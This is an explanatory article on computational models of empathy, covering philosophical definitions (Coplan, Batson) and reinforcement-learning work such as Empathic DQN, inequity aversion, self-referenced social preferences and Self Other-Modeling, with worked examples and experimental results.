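# Computational Models of Empathy in Artificial Agents

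## What empathy means and what an agent would need to have it

Computational models of empathy are programs that represent the situation of another agent, human or artificial, and use that representation in choosing what to do. Some run robots or on-screen characters that hold conversations; *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) gives virtual counselling and adaptive tutoring as typical uses. Others are small learning agents that move around a grid or play a simple game. Researchers build these to study one part of empathy at a time.

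The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the English word "empathy" in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". He had in mind the philosopher Theodor Lipps, who had taken the term from the theory of art and applied it to knowledge of other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* recounts that earlier writers, including David Hume and Adam Smith, discussed much of the same subject under the name "sympathy". In *These Things Called Empathy*, the psychologist Batson (2011) traces much of the later confusion to researchers' use of the word to answer two different questions: how a person can know what another is thinking and feeling, and what leads a person to respond with care to another's suffering. A good answer to one may not answer the other, since a confidence trickster, for example, can know what a victim is thinking and feeling without caring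 about the victim's suffering.

### Coplan's definition

The philosopher Amy Coplan argued for a narrow definition of empathy in *Will the Real Empathy Please Stand Up?* (2011). In this account, empathy is a complex, imaginative process in which the observer "simulates another person's situated psychological states" while staying clear about which states are the other's and which are the observer's own. A situated state is what someone believes, wants or feels given their own circumstances, information and history. Coplan's chapter in the collection *Empathy* (2011) explains the remaining terms. "Complex" means the process is both cognitive and affective. "Imaginative" means that perceiving the other person triggers a representation of their states but gives no direct access to them. "Simulates" means the observer replicates or reconstructs the other's experience.

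Reiljan's thesis on Coplan's proposal, *From Defining Empathy to Mapping Empathy* (2016), identifies three conditions the proposal sets for empathy. Affective matching requires the other person's emotional state to cause the same kind of state in the observer. Other-oriented perspective-taking requires the observer to imagine being the other person, in that person's position and with that person's values and beliefs. Self-other differentiation requires the observer to keep track of which of these states are their own and which are the other person's.

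Batson gives the example of a listener who meets a friend for lunch. The friend is distracted and low, and after a while she starts to cry because her employer is cutting jobs, including hers. She says she is hurt and a bit scared, but not angry.

Emotional contagion is catching another person's emotion without representing it as theirs. For example, a listener's mood might sink along with that of a friend who has been laid off, before she has explained anything, and the listener might put it down to a bad morning. In self-oriented perspective-taking, one imagines oneself, with one's own values, in the other's position. If the listener has savings and has wanted to leave a similar job for years, imagining being laid off might bring something close to relief. Coplan calls this "pseudo-empathy", and in this case it reflects the listener's feelings about losing a job rather than the friend's.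 Empathy in Coplan's sense would start from what the job meant to the friend and what losing it will do to her. The listener would then recognize her hurt and fear and feel some of both, while knowing that they are the friend's emotions.

Empathic concern is the motivation to promote another's welfare, and Coplan's three conditions do not include it. The listener may feel sorry for the friend and want to help without sharing her fear. Concern is also different from being upset. Batson's listener remembers talk of job cuts at their own workplace and grows anxious. Such anxiety tends to motivate people to relieve their own discomfort, which they can often do by leaving. Batson cites a study in which parents at high risk of abusing a child more often reported distress at an infant's cry, while those at low risk reported more sympathy and compassion.

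### Rival definitions and the charge of narrowness

Few researchers use the word as strictly as Coplan does. Batson counts eight states that go by the name:

- knowing another's thoughts and feelings
- copying another's posture or neural activity
- coming to feel the same emotion
- projecting oneself into another's situation
- imagining how the other thinks and feels
- imagining how one would think and feel oneself
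- feeling distress at another's suffering
- feeling for the person who suffers

Batson regards these as separate psychological states, not parts of one thing, and finds no historical or logical reason to prefer one set of labels over another.

Other psychologists define empathy more broadly. Ezra Stotland's 1969 definition covers any emotional reaction to perceiving that someone else is having an emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this includes envy and pleasure at another's misfortune. Martin Hoffman required only that a person's feelings fit the other's situation better than their own situation. By that standard, an adult who feels sad watching a child play happily, knowing that the child has a serious illness and is unaware of it, is empathising, although their feelings are opposites. Zaki and Ochsner (2016), in *Empathy*, use three components, which are experience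 sharing, mentalizing (working out what others think and feel) and prosocial motivation. The primatologist Frans de Waal compares empathy to a Russian doll, with contagion at the core and perspective-taking in the outer layers, and he applies the term even when only the core is present.

Another approach is to base the requirements for empathy on the system's intended use. In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, Schaich Borg and Read (2024) divide empathy into seventeen capabilities and requirements and consider which ones a given product needs. A program that answers medical questions online needs only a rough idea of whether the patient is frightened. An assistant that guides a disoriented person home needs to know whether that person has noticed the traffic lights. By the criteria Schaich Borg and Read take from the medical literature, a system meant to make patients feel truly cared for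 would need feelings of its own, and they say nobody knows how to build such a system.

Many find Coplan's definition of empathy too narrow. The philosopher Dan Zahavi holds that people often just see that someone is happy, as when a person smiles because a loved one has walked in, without imagining anything or sharing the happiness. He thinks this deserves the name "empathy" as much as what Coplan describes. A milder objection would keep Coplan's distinctions but speak of several kinds of empathy. In *Defining Empathy*, Christian Miller (2011) questioned whether the distinctions were needed and whether Coplan had drawn them correctly.

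Coplan replies, in Reiljan's reconstruction, that the processes differ in their causes, effects, subjective feel and brain activity, so calling them all kinds of empathy suggests a common nature they do not have. Researchers also use the finer labels inconsistently, with some including plain contagion in "emotional empathy" and others excluding it. Coplan also argues on practical grounds that people who imagine themselves in another's place tend to believe they have understood that person, treat the person accordingly, and become absorbed in their own distress.

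Reiljan answers by comparing empathy to memory. Remembering how to tie a shoelace and remembering a wedding depend on different brain systems, and patients can lose one ability and keep the other, yet psychologists call both memory without harm. This is a good argument for using one word, and probably no fact could settle which process should be called empathy. But catching a feeling, projecting one's own and reconstructing someone else's are still different processes, and a programmer needs to distinguish them because a program can easily have one without the others.

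Affective matching is the weakest of the three conditions. Requiring identical feelings is too strict, and Batson objects that those who require only similar feelings never say how similar they must be. Reiljan shows why this is hard to specify. Mild sadness at someone's bereavement may be enough from an acquaintance but insulting from a close friend. A nervous flyer who boards anyway may feel best understood by a friend who is proud and not afraid. Reiljan proposes that the person receiving empathy should decide what counts as success. Judging empathy by its outward signs raises a related worry. Bollen (2023), in *Towards a Clear and Fair Conceptualization of Empathy*, argues that narrow assumptions about how people express their experience have reserved the concept for those whom others perceive as neurotypical.

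### Simulating a mind or applying a theory of it

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and to predict behaviour from them. Schaich Borg and Read describe a standard test that uses a short cartoon. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble.

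There are two main accounts of how people get this right. According to theory theory, they apply general knowledge about minds. For example, they might infer the answer from the rule that people believe an object is where they last saw it. According to simulation theory, which the philosopher Robert Gordon put forward in 1986, people use their own decision-making. They pretend to have left the room, set aside what they know about the box, and notice where they would then look. The usual mistake in simulation is forgetting to set something aside. Someone who doesn't set aside what they know about the box will predict that Sally will look there.

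A simulator needs no knowledge of psychological laws and should do well with people much like itself, but it will make errors wherever it overlooks a difference between itself and the other person. A theorist can in principle describe minds quite unlike its own, but it needs a source for its theory. Supporters of simulation point to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when a monkey reaches for something and when it watches another monkey reach. Batson warns against relying too heavily on such findings. He notes that people watch someone filing papers without any urge to copy the movement, and that they also learn about others from memory, from general knowledge and from being told. Coplan's definition requires simulation, but Schaich Borg and Read see no obvious reason why a machine must simulate if it can predict accurately by other means.

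### Rewards, values and policies

Many agents in this field use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) uses a game simple enough to explain the vocabulary. An agent moves around a 15-by-15 grid that contains three items of food. It receives a reward of 1 for each item and loses 0.01 for each step.

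The state is the current arrangement of the grid. The reward function is the rule that scores each step. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The value function, often written Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Kuhn and colleagues multiply each later step's reward by a further factor of 0.98, so that distant rewards count for slightly less. If the last item is one square away, stepping onto it is worth 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If it is two squares away, the step towards it earns −0.01 at once and leads to a position worth 0.99, so its value is −0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.96. That step has a high value even though its immediate reward is negative. A policy may always choose the action with the highest Q, or it may choose at random but favour the better actions.

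Knowing another agent's policy means knowing what it will do. Knowing its reward function means knowing, in a thin sense, what it wants, and knowing its value function means knowing how promising it considers its current position. Knowing the policy in one setting is not enough to determine the reward or value function. An agent walking to the lower left of the grid may be rewarded for reaching the food there or for reaching that edge, and until the food moves, an observer can predict its path equally well without knowing which.

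Kuhn and colleagues implement simulation theory in a program. They first train an agent on a food game, then copy its networks, which interpret the grid, predict the result of each action and assign values. The copy serves as an initial model of a second agent, whose reward comes from reaching the lower-left edge. It receives only the changing grid, with no labels showing which moving objects are agents, and the grid also contains a decoy that moves at random. Training adjusts the copy to predict what happens next, assuming that an agent built roughly like itself is choosing the moves, and a penalty discourages large departures from the original. When the adjusted copy played the edge game itself, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and nearly as well as the agent it had observed.

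This small demonstration used five runs, one decoy, a fully visible grid, and an observer with the same architecture as the agent it observed. It still shows simulation with a correction. The observer kept much of its starting knowledge about how actions change the world but had to revise its values, because the other agent did not value food.

Other programs mix the two accounts. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) appeal to simulation theory. Their agent is based on active inference, a framework from neuroscience that treats perception and action as ways of minimising a single quantity, free energy. Its model of its opponent has the same structure as its model of itself. But a separate module makes the predictions by estimating traits such as the opponent's bias towards cooperating and its readiness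 to return a favour, which is closer to using a small theory of opponents than to putting oneself in their place.

### The conditions as checks on a program

Each of Coplan's conditions has a counterpart that a researcher can look for in code. For affective matching, the program needs a variable that represents the other's state on the same scale as the variable for its own, such as a number for how good the other's prospects look. A researcher can test this by changing the other's real state, holding everything about the focal agent (the agent whose empathy is in question) fixed, and seeing whether the variable changes and how close it comes to the true value. Someone still has to set a threshold for how close is close enough, so the problem of deciding how similar two feelings must be remains. Such a variable also falls short of Coplan's condition, which requires the observer to enter the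 matching state rather than merely record it.

Other-oriented perspective-taking requires a program to model the other agent based on where that agent is, what it has seen, and what it wants. A test based on the Sally-Anne cartoon would change only what the other agent has witnessed and check whether the program's estimate of that agent's belief changes too. Schaich Borg and Read note that many artificial empathy systems read a person's emotion from video of the face and cannot represent what that person can see or know, so they could not pass this test. Goals need a separate test in which the other agent wants something different from the program, because a program that assumes the other agent shares its own rewards will answer correctly as long as both want the same things.

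To differentiate self from other, an agent needs to label each variable with whose state it describes. Albarracin and colleagues' agent starts each interaction with two separate models and records every round of a game as a pair, its own action followed by the opponent's. If it lost track of the order, it could not tell whether it was exploiting the opponent or being exploited. A researcher can test the label by changing something that concerns only the agent itself, such as its battery level, and checking that its estimate of the other's state does not change.

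This section interprets the conditions functionally, as concerning what a program represents, where the representation comes from and what the program does with it. They do not assume that the machine feels anything. Whether a machine without feelings can empathise in the full sense is a separate dispute. Albarracin and colleagues likewise restrict "empathy" in their paper to a sense that leaves out shared feeling.

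A functional reading is still stricter than one based only on outward behaviour. *SENSE-7* (2025), a scheme for rating conversations with AI systems, treats any inner mechanism of emotional resonance as irrelevant and rates whether the user perceives that the system has understood. This is sensible for rating conversations, but a system can give a sympathetic reply without representing the person it is replying to. Schaich Borg and Read report that people responded well when ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear that someone had splashed bleach in their eye. A program with no variable for the person could print the same sentence whenever it detected the word "bleach".

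### The Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent could pass all of these checks and still not be kind. This is easiest to see in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Albarracin and colleagues use the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, the focal agent's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
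| **Focal agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Focal agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. But whatever the other does, each player scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two selfish players therefore score 1 each. This makes the game a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so than if everyone cooperates.

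Suppose the focal agent has a good theory of mind and expects the other to cooperate with probability p. Cooperating then brings it 3p on average, and defecting brings 5p + (1 − p), which is 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p, which is at least 1 and is largest when the agent is sure the other will cooperate. Better prediction therefore changes how much a selfish agent expects to gain from defecting, but gives it no reason to cooperate.

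Albarracin and colleagues found the same in simulation over repeated rounds. Letting a purely self-interested agent learn about its opponent did not materially increase cooperation. The agent cooperated reliably only when it also gave enough weight (λ) to the opponent's payoffs in its own choices.

The arithmetic above covers a single round. Over many rounds, a player may have selfish reasons to cooperate, because a partner who answers defection with defection leaves the defector worse off in later rounds. Albarracin and colleagues report that planning several rounds ahead strongly increased cooperation against tit-for-tat, a strategy that repeats its opponent's last move. An agent that cooperates with such a partner may be acting for the partner's benefit or only for its own, and we may not be able to tell which from its moves.

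## Judging another's situation by one's own rewards

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can read the other's payoffs from the table. A robot that shares a room with a cat can see where the cat is, but not how good or bad that position is for the cat. The simplest way for the robot to estimate this is to calculate how good the position would be for itself.

People often judge another's situation by imagining themselves in it. Someone watching a tightrope walker, for example, may feel afraid because they would be afraid on the rope themselves. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) start from this example in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* and turn the habit into an algorithm, Empathic DQN. They had in mind robots whose reward function covers the task but omits harms the designer did not foresee, such as vacuuming the cat. They argue that some rewards carry over from one agent to another.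 If a robot has learned that falls damage it, it can reasonably assume that a fall would damage most other bodies too.

### Swapping places with a cat

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to estimate the value function Q from experience. Empathic DQN trains two networks. The first estimates the agent's own expected future reward in the usual way. The second, Q_emp, combines that estimate with one for the other agent, and the agent picks the action with the highest Q_emp.

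After each step, the program takes the new state s′ and builds a copy, s′_swap, in which the two agents have exchanged positions. It then uses the ordinary network to estimate what s′_swap would be worth to itself. The two networks learn towards these targets:

own value: y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

empathic value: y_emp = (1 − λ) · y + λ · γ · max Q(s′_swap, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, γ makes later rewards count for less, and "max" selects the best next action a′. Bussmann and colleagues write the formula with a selfishness parameter equal to 1 − λ. At λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at λ = 1 it maximizes only its estimate of the other's reward.

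Suppose that taking a battery is worth 6 to the robot and makes the other's position worth 2, while leaving it is worth 5 to the robot and makes the other's position worth 4. At λ = 0 the robot takes the battery. At λ = 0.5 taking it scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.5, so the robot leaves it. The robot switches from taking the battery to leaving it at λ = 1/3, where the two options score the same.

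In the cat experiment, the robot earns 1 for every step it stays operative, up to 500 steps, and the cat wanders at random. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right of the other does the harm. The episode ends if the cat harms the robot, while the cat disappears if the robot harms it. The robot receives no penalty for harming the cat and even benefits, because the cat was the only danger in the room. But the robot learns from its own collisions that having the cat directly above it is bad. When it considers moving directly above the cat, the swap puts the cat directly above the robot, so Q_emp falls.

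Over five runs, robots with a higher λ harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps, though they eventually learned to survive without harming the cat. An ordinary DQN with a penalty of 100 for harming the cat also did less harm, but the empathic version has the advantage that nobody had to think of that penalty in advance.

The second experiment places a robot and a human on a grid with nine batteries. The first battery an agent collects is worth 1, and each later one is worth 0.1 less than the one before, counted separately for each agent. An agent that takes all nine gets 5.4, while a split of five and four is worth 7.4 in total. The state includes how many batteries each agent has collected, so the swap gives the robot the human's battery count as well as the human's location.

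Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller total reward divided by the sum of the two totals, which is 1 for an even division and 0 if one side gets nothing. Equality was highest at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0 the robot hoarded batteries, and at λ = 0.75 it took too few and ended up with less than the human, even though the human moved at random.

Both demonstrations are small, and the method's main assumption holds in them by design. The collision rule treats the robot and the cat alike, and batteries lose value for the human on the same schedule as for the robot. Hand-written code builds the swapped state, even when the cat is out of the robot's sight, and the program considers only the nearest other agent. The "max" in the formula also assumes that the other will go on to act as well as the robot would, which is untrue of a cat or a human moving at random. If the robot has never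 been in the other's position, its estimate is little more than a guess. Bussmann and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for visiting such positions.

This method has the advantage of needing no evidence about what the other agent wants. The cat moves at random, so its steps don't show whether it minds being hurt. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, could therefore learn almost nothing about what the cat wants. Judging by one's own rewards gives a usable answer at the first meeting, so Bussmann and colleagues propose it as a starting assumption for a robot that encounters a new kind of agent.

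### Inequity aversion as a learning objective

Much of the research on cooperation among learning agents avoids the problem of estimating others' outcomes by giving each agent the others' rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this with a model from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes in either direction. In a group of N agents, agent i's utility is

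U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where both sums run over the other agents j. The parameter α sets how much an agent loses by being behind, and β how much it loses by being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe these as crude models of envy and guilt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the other gets 0, so guilt reduces the 5 to 5 − 5β. For an inequity-averse player with β above 0.4, this is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1. Such a player therefore does best to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

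In longer games, agents earn rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards step by step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues instead gave every agent a running total of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade, and applied the penalties to differences between those totals.

They tested this in two five-player games in which eating an apple gives a player a reward of 1. In Clean Up, waste builds up in a river and stops apples growing in a separate field. Someone has to clean the river, but cleaning brings no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, players can fine each other, which takes 1 from the reward of the player who imposes the fine and 50 from the target's.

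Guilt worked well in Clean Up. In groups where all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy did not help there, since fining someone does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, envy was much more effective than guilt. A single envious agent could keep the group from stripping the patches by fining those who took too much, though the group lost much of its income to the fines. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared, which suggests that the penalties work by immediately punishing an agent for choices that would hurt the group only later.

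Neither parameter amounts to empathic concern. In a side experiment, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, even though they gained nothing. Guilty agents gave away their own apples, but Hughes and colleagues found them easy to exploit. Guilt produced cooperation in Clean Up only when most of the group had it.

### Estimating the other's reward from one's own

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) object that agents outside a simulation rarely have access to each other's rewards. People cannot see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. The paper's agents keep preferences such as inequity aversion but have to estimate other agents' rewards.

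During training, each agent receives a record of what every other agent observed and did, but only its own rewards. Agent i trains a model f_i to predict its own reward from what it observed before a step (o), what it did (a), and what it observed afterwards (o′). Training reduces the average squared error:

loss = ½ · average of (f_i(o_i, a_i, o_i′) − r_i)²

The agent then applies the same model to a step taken by agent j:

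r̂_ij = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j′)

The result, r̂_ij, estimates what agent i would have earned if j's step had been its own. This works because every observation is centred on the agent that has it, so eating an apple looks much the same whoever eats it. If an agent spends all its time cleaning, its model might get worse at predicting apple rewards, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps retraining the model on them. For the first 20,000 steps, the model trains but its estimates do not affect behaviour.

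Mohamed and colleagues used these estimates in three social preferences. A benevolent agent gains when the others' average outcome rises. An inequity-averse agent follows the Fehr–Schmidt formula. An agent with a social value orientation, a measure from social psychology, combines its own outcome and the others' in a fixed ratio.

The estimates can enter learning at two points. In Self-Referenced Reward (SRR), the agent adds the social term to its own reward and learns from the total. Self-Referenced Advantage (SRA) leaves the reward alone and changes how strongly the agent reinforces each action. Learners of this type have a critic, a network V that estimates how well things will go from a given position. An action becomes more likely if things went better than the critic expected. With SRA, agent i also scores the other agent's step with its own critic:

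δ_ij = r̂_ij + γ · V_i(o_j′) − V_i(o_j)

The score is positive if the step went better for j than i would have expected in j's position. Agent i accumulates these scores over later steps, averages them over the other agents, and adds the result to the score of its own action. Actions that tend to precede better-than-expected outcomes for others therefore become more likely, even though i receives no extra reward for them.

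SRR has an optional look-ahead, in which agent i adds its own critic's value for j's next position, so that its judgement of j includes what j can expect to earn. Without it, SRR uses only a running total of past rewards, which makes an agent that has just cleaned the river look badly off, although apples will soon grow for it. In both cases, every part of the judgement comes from agent i's own experience.

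### Results in three games

Mohamed and colleagues tested their agents in Clean Up, Commons Harvest (a seven-player game like Harvest), and Escape Room. In Escape Room with five agents, at least three must pull a lever together to open a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point of reward, and each agent standing at the open door gains 10. The highest possible total is 17, when three agents pull and two leave. A selfish agent never learns to pull, because pulling lowers its own reward and benefits only other agents.

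The table gives the group's total return, averaged over eight training runs.

| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 211 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 657 |
| Benevolent, own estimates (SRA) | 15.7 | 1,286 | 416 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | −1,935 |
| Inequity-averse, own estimates (SRR with look-ahead) | 17.0 | 1,353 | 271 |

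Agents that never saw another's reward did much better than selfish agents in all three games. In Escape Room, an agent that has gone through the open door has learned that this is worth 10, and it uses that value when it sees another agent there. In the same game, benevolent agents using SRR without the look-ahead failed because they never reached the open door and so had no reward to recognise in others.

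In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents harvested more when they used their own estimates of other agents' rewards than when they saw the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards were misleading, since an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating. Mohamed and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly. The comparison is also uneven, because only the agents that used estimates had the look-ahead. Adding it roughly doubled their harvest, so it probably accounts for much of their lead.

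Estimating rewards worked least well in Commons Harvest. The reward model relied on image features that the agents had learned for choosing actions, and the fine of 50 dominated what it learned. Benevolent agents using SRA still ate their apples about four times later in the game than selfish agents, which gave the patches time to regrow. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards spent the game fining each other, which made their total reward large and negative.

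Whether it is better to build a preference into the reward or into SRA depends on the preference. Inequity aversion worked only through the reward, where being ahead brings a penalty that the agent can learn to avoid. In SRA, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores. Benevolence was generally safer in SRA, but its effect weakens in larger groups because each agent's action changes the average less. In Escape Room, benevolent SRA agents collected 93 per cent of the possible return with five players and none with twelve.

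### Who does the cleaning

The benevolent agents with true rewards had the highest Clean Up total in the table, but they shared the work and the apples unequally. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. A benevolent preference does not discourage this, since it gives an apple the same weight whichever other agent eats it.

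Benevolent agents using their own estimates and SRA left the poorest member with 83 apples on average, but the two poorest still did 89 per cent of the cleaning. The inequity-averse agents with SRR and the look-ahead shared the work far more evenly. Their two poorest members did 51 per cent of the cleaning, compared with an equal share of 40 per cent, and the poorest earned about 250. As a group, they harvested about 12 per cent less than the benevolent agents with true rewards.

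Estimating others' rewards from one's own experience does not by itself make a group fairer. In SRR, benevolent agents that used this kind of estimate split into eaters and cleaners, just as they did with true rewards. The Commons Harvest results also call for caution, because the poorest member did best in a control group whose social term only rescaled each agent's own rewards and contained no information about anyone else.

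In Escape Room, the same three agents pulled the lever at a loss in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns across episodes and used it to reduce the value of the agent's gains if it had been ahead. The agents then shared the pulling, and among inequity-averse agents the worst-off member gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1. However, the group's total return fell to about 13. The agents could not coordinate their turns, so too many or too few often pulled at once. A shared ledger of true returns did not help, which suggests that the problem was coordination rather than poor estimates.

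### Smaller views and different values

In the main experiments, every agent could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that saw only a 15-by-15 window around themselves. Agent i then had to judge j's situation from j's window, which might show a place i had never been.

Benevolent SRA agents still harvested about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, as they had with the full map. In Commons Harvest they harvested 646, compared with 187 for selfish agents. The inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead, which had shared the work evenly, harvested nothing in Clean Up without a memory and only about 400 apples with one.

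The agents' reward estimates were still accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. The problem was the look-ahead. Without it, the same agents harvested 111 apples. Agents with access to the true rewards harvested 573 without the look-ahead and none with it. A critic can badly misjudge the value of an unfamiliar window, and an agent that dislikes being ahead then reacts to a gap that does not exist. Recognising that another agent has just eaten an apple is evidently easier than judging its prospects from its position.

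An agent that judges others by its own rewards cannot detect that they value something differently. Mohamed and colleagues changed Clean Up so that two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. If the agents judge by their own rewards, those two overestimate what an apple is worth to the other three, and the other three underestimate what it is worth to those two.

The self-referenced agents still divided the returns more evenly than agents that used the true rewards. Among benevolent agents, the poorest earned 101 with estimates and 1 with true rewards. Among inequity-averse agents, the figures were 224 and 117. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so they earned about twice the return.

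However, this also happened with true rewards. Agents that could see the difference in values did not act on it, so, as Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment cannot show whether failing to see it does harm. The test was also mild, because all five agents liked apples. An agent that wrongly assumes another likes apples exactly as much as it does will still be right to want the other to get apples.

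### The golden-rule objection

Bussmann and colleagues present their method as a version of the golden rule, treating others as one would like to be treated. They also name its obvious weakness, which is that others may want different things. A robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not reward a cat. When Empathic DQN puts the robot in the cat's place, it gives a high value to any position near the socket. If the robot could carry the cat, it would score well for taking it there. Raising λ would make this worse, because the robot would give more weight to an outcome that only a robot would want.

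In Coplan's terms, this is self-oriented perspective-taking. The program represents some of the other agent's circumstances, including its location, how many batteries it has and, in the work of Mohamed and colleagues, what it observes, but it cannot represent that the other agent wants something different. In a passage that Reiljan quotes, Coplan allows that this kind of perspective-taking can give some understanding of another person when the two people are very alike, or when almost anyone would respond to the situation in the same way. The experiments that worked fit this description closely, because physical harm is bad for nearly anything with a body, and in most of the games the agents shared a single reward function.

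Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, calls the difficulty the Cherry Pie Problem. A host who loves cherry pie should not serve it to a guest who loathes it. The host could imagine having the guest's tastes, but Schwitzgebel argues that this is needlessly complicated when the host could just serve what the guest prefers. It is also hard to know which of one's own desires and beliefs to change in imagination and which to keep. In extreme cases there may be no right answer, as when someone asks what treat they would want if they were a show poodle.

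Defenders of the golden rule reply that this objection misreads it. *Golden rule reasoning, moral judgment, and law* favours the philosopher R. M. Hare's account, on which the rule forbids double standards between relevantly similar cases and does not license people to impose their own tastes. On that account, the guest's dislike of cherry pie would presumably be a relevant difference. This may well answer the objection to the golden rule as a moral principle, but the objection still applies to the programs, because they judge the other's situation by their own rewards. To follow Hare's account, they would need to know what the other prefers.

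Bussmann and colleagues consider two ways to change the rule. The silver rule says not to do to others what one would not want done to oneself, and a program could approximate it by projecting only negative rewards. This would stop the robot from taking the cat to the socket, but it would still go wrong when something harms only the robot. For example, a robot that water would ruin might keep a duck out of a pond. The platinum rule says to treat others as they would want, so the program must learn the other's rewards, for instance from the other's behaviour.

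Schwitzgebel proposes starting from concern for someone close and extending it to others who are relevantly similar, rather than imagining oneself in their place. Someone who knows what their young sister enjoys can guess what other girls her age would enjoy. A robot could likewise use what it had learned about one cat to judge another cat's situation, which should work better than using itself as the model. The robot would still have to learn about the first cat from the cat itself. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other agent signal when something very bad has happened to it. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could start from its own reward model and correct it by watching what others do.

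## Correcting for the other's different goals and beliefs

Mohamed and colleagues suggest adjusting a model of oneself to fit what others do, an idea that predates their work. In most versions, the agent keeps nearly all of its self-model and replaces one part, such as its goal or its beliefs. It assumes that the other shares every part it keeps, so the part it replaces determines which others it can understand.

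### Guessing the goal behind an action

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called Self Other-Modeling (SOM). When two players share a grid and neither can see the other's goal, each works out which goal would have led it to act as the other did.

Each agent has one neural network with three inputs: the state of the grid, the acting player's goal, and the goal of the player it faces. The network outputs a policy and an estimate of how well things will go. The agent uses the same weights in two ways:

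to act: f(grid from my position, my goal, my guess at your goal)

to infer: f(grid from your position, my guess at your goal, my goal)

At the start of an episode, the agent's guess gives every possible goal the same probability. When the other player moves, the agent runs the second version to find the probability it assigns to that move. The loss is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The agent then adjusts the guess to reduce the loss, without changing the network's weights. In most experiments, it makes ten adjustments per move. Goals come from a fixed list and cannot change by small amounts, so the adjustments use a continuous approximation. The agent then feeds the most likely goal to the first version and chooses its own move. The weights change only at the end of the episode, based on the agent's own reward.

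In the coin game, two agents move on an 8-by-8 grid that holds four coins in each of three colours. Each agent is assigned one colour as its goal and takes ten steps. Both receive the same reward, which depends on how many coins of each colour they collect together. It is the sum of the squared counts for the two goal colours, minus the squared count for the third. A pair that collects three coins of each goal colour and two of the third scores 9 + 9 − 4 = 14. Each agent knows its own colour, so it needs to work out which of the other two is its partner's and which lowers the reward.

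If the partner steps towards a cyan coin, the agent's own network might give that step a probability of 0.7 with cyan as the goal and 0.2 with red. The loss would be 0.36 for cyan and 1.61 for red, so the adjustments would move the guess towards cyan.

SOM agents collected clearly more coins in the partner's colour than in the harmful third colour. Raileanu and colleagues also trained agents to predict the partner's next move without inferring a goal. Those agents predicted about half the moves correctly, but they collected as many harmful coins as coins in the partner's colour.

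SOM was also tested in a competitive game and a cooperative one. In the recipe game, players compete for ingredients too scarce for both, and SOM agents won 75 to 80 per cent of the time against agents without the method. They used their knowledge of the opponent's goal to beat it, so the method does not in itself involve concern for others. In the door game, one agent must stand on a switch to open the door to the other's goal, and both gain 3 if either reaches its goal. SOM's lead was smaller in this game. An agent can use its own policy to interpret a partner on the switch only after it has learned to play that role.

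Across the three games, the guess about the goal became correct and stayed correct in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, four fifths of those successes came within the first five steps.

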